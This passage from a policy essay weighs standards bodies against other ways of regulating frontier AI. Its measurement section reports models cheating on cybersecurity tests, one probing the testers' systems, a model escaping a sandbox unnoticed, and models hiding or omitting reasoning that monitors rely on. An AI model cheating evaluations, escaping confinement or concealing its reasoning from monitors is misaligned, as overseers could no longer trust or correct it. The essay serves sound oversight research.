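Countries vote at ISO, so companies have no formal veto, but they can influence what countries propose. INCITS's *AI*, the 2024 web page of the American committee that advises on SC 42's work, lists a vice chair from Google and an international representative from Microsoft. The other two officers came from the consultancy Accenture and a smaller company, CertientAI. These positions give companies access to the process but don't show that they control it. Still, companies whose products would fail a strict test help decide what the test requires, and a committee seeking consensus will find it hard to adopt a numerical threshold that a large participant's current model can't meet.

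Boiler makers also helped to write the boiler code, but so did insurers and others who wanted fewer explosions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could play a similar part in AI, because they want to prevent claims without driving clients away with needless requirements. Most of their clients would be companies that build on others' models, so insurers would learn less about frontier developers. Their financial interest in preventing damage also extends only as far as their liability. An insurer whose policy pays at most $100 million loses the same amount whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion.

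A more promising safeguard is a regulator that can reject the committee's text and write its own. Developers then have a reason to accept a strict but workable standard, since refusing it might leave them with a worse one. The threat has to be believable, and the European Commission's is not, because it has no plans to use its power to write common specifications.

### Measuring the danger

Even an independent committee that worked quickly would need a reliable way to measure what it wanted to limit. Some basic choices about how to measure frontier models are still unsettled. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report, for example, called the choice of baseline, against which a new model is compared, an open question. If 5% of novices could complete a dangerous laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 18% with models already on the market, and 20% with a new model, the new model would add 15 percentage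 points by the first baseline and two by the second. It could therefore fail or pass a ten-point threshold depending only on the baseline.

A pass mark means little if a model can reach it by getting around the task instead of solving it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all five cheating. AISI treats its counts of cheating attempts as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some. On one task, which a setup mistake had made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems and set off a security alert.

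The most recent warning is about monitoring. Developers often have a second model watch an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes as it works. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several properties that make this monitoring possible were weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

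The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives figures from three of the tests:

- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any steps that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed problems worth about six minutes.
- Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
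- In the weakest simulated sandbox, an environment meant to confine an agent, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. Earlier models stayed below 15%.

The sandbox result needs careful interpretation because AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off. The model refused to try to escape in 64% of runs. It escaped unnoticed in 45% of the remaining runs, or about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor saw the model's actions but not its written reasoning, so the test shows how well oversight works without that reasoning. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complex steps.

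If a committee had started work in January 2025 on a standard requiring developers to have a monitor read every agent's reasoning, the standard would have appeared in July 2026 on an 18-month schedule. By then *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, had warned that such methods might degrade, and AISI's measurements followed five months later. On a 36-month schedule, the standard would remain a draft until January 2028.

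Developers could have met this requirement by running the monitor, even as it caught less, and kept any presumption of conformity that came with meeting it. Some might also have spent less on other methods, such as examining a model's internal activity, because those methods did not count toward meeting the standard.

The standard might have done some good if it had required developers to preserve readable reasoning, since their choices do affect it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over what their reasoning reveals. But models also got better at reasoning without writing when pretraining made them better at predicting text. A committee could discourage developers from giving models more of that control, but it could hardly forbid them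 to train better models.

A requirement based on results would have stayed useful longer than one based on a method. The standard could have required developers to plant 100 sabotage attempts among each new agent's tasks and show that their monitoring caught at least 95. A developer whose monitoring missed too many attempts because the model hid its reasoning would then have failed, whatever kind of monitor it used. *AI Security Priorities* recommends similar measures for monitoring, such as how quickly it detects a problem and how often it raises a false alarm.

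Even if the monitor caught all 100 planted attempts, its true miss rate could still be about 3%, since a monitor with that rate would catch all 100 about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A 3% miss rate is high for an agent that carries out thousands of tasks a day. The planted attempts would also have to resemble real ones, and UK AISI found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

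Aviation also relies on indirect evidence, so imperfect measurement does not rule out a useful standard. But flight software behaves in a test much as it does in the air, and engineers have compared the two for decades. The measurement objection is the hardest of the four to answer, because changing a committee's voting rules or schedule would not produce a reliable test.

### Standards in preparation

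The project closest to the proposal is INCITS 594, an American framework for managing the unique risks of frontier AI, including cybersecurity and biological threats. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people in June to help write it. The Frontier Model Forum's executive director publicly supports the project. It apparently has no publication year yet, since its full number ends in "202x".

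SC 42's work is broader. Singapore has proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarks and red teaming for generative AI. A second project, ISO/IEC TS 25568, would give guidance on the risks of generative AI. Its *New Work Item Proposal* argued that no standard defined who was responsible for managing those risks. ISO/IEC opened a ballot on the project in October 2024.

NIST is trying to speed up standards development by writing early "zero drafts" that standards bodies can take over. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) responds to the outline for one of these, on testing and evaluation. NIST also released a preliminary draft on AI and cybersecurity in December 2025, according to the National Law Review. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology, already published baseline security requirements for AI systems in 2025.

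Standards bodies could draw on proposals from the Frontier Model Forum, which is not itself a standards body. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the Forum's scale for rating jailbreaks by the abilities they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use.

| Document | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| INCITS 594 | Frontier AI risk management | Seeking participants, June 2026 |
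| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Testing generative AI | Proposal before SC 42, April 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 25568 | Risks of generative AI | Project ballot opened, October 2024 |
| NIST zero draft | AI testing and evaluation | Outline, September 2025 |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | AI and cybersecurity | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
| ETSI TS 104 223 | Baseline security for AI systems | Published, April 2025 |
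| Frontier Model Forum scale | Severity of jailbreaks | Proposal, November 2026 |

Of the documents in this table, only ETSI's is finished, and it covers security, where engineers already had established controls to build on. AISI and other government institutes contribute test results and methods, but their research reports are not binding. None of the documents is known to contain an agreed threshold at which a developer must hold back a model.

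### Other ways to set the rules

A legislature could use other institutions, or give standards bodies a smaller part.

| Option | Speed | Expertise | Independence from developers | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus standard cited in law | Slow | High if developers take part | Mixed | Strong once the law cites it |
| Code of practice | Under a year in the EU | High | Depends on who drafts it | Depends on the law behind it |
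| Rules written by a regulator | Fast if it has staff and powers | Depends on hiring | Potentially high | Strong |
| Licensed private auditors | Fast once licensing exists | Potentially high | Weak if developers choose them | Strong if a release needs their approval |
| Standards for stable parts only | Faster, because some exist | High | Mixed | Strong, but only for those parts |

**Codes of practice** can be quick, as the EU's was, but they need a law behind them. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement with the White House that includes independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). President Trump said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).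 The agreement resembles the chemical industry's disappointing Responsible Care programme, but the promised audits are an advantage over that programme's early years if a bad audit has consequences.

Rules written by a regulator would suit the most dangerous subjects, because government scientists can use classified information. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have NIST, the national laboratories and the security and health agencies publish hazard levels within six months. It is modeled on biosafety levels and nuclear hazard categories, and would place independent examiners inside the companies. Six months is enough time to choose thresholds, but probably not to solve the problems with the tests. A regulator could change a bad threshold without waiting for a committee to agree, but it would have to compete with the developers for staff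 and could face political pressure to relax the rules.

Licensed private auditors could update their tests as models changed, while a regulator judged the results and withdrew licences from careless auditors. Boiler inspectors are a partial precedent. The regulator could assign auditors to developers and pay them from an industry levy so that they did not compete for clients. However, it might struggle to find enough qualified people who had not recently worked for the companies they would examine.

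**Standards for the stable parts of frontier safety** fit what standards bodies already do well. A committee could specify how to protect model weights, what an incident report must contain, and how to record which version of a model an assessor tested and with which tools. Standards for securing agents could come next. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) reports that when NIST asked how to secure agents, respondents most often requested measures such as limited credentials and monitoring that can undo an agent's actions. An engineer can test whether an agent's password opens a database it shouldn't, however capable the model is.

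This last option works best with a regulator that sets the danger thresholds and decides whether a model may be released. As in the EU, any presumption of conformity would have to apply only to the requirements that the standards cover. Otherwise, a developer could use excellent security and complete records to defend releasing a model that nobody had shown to be safe.
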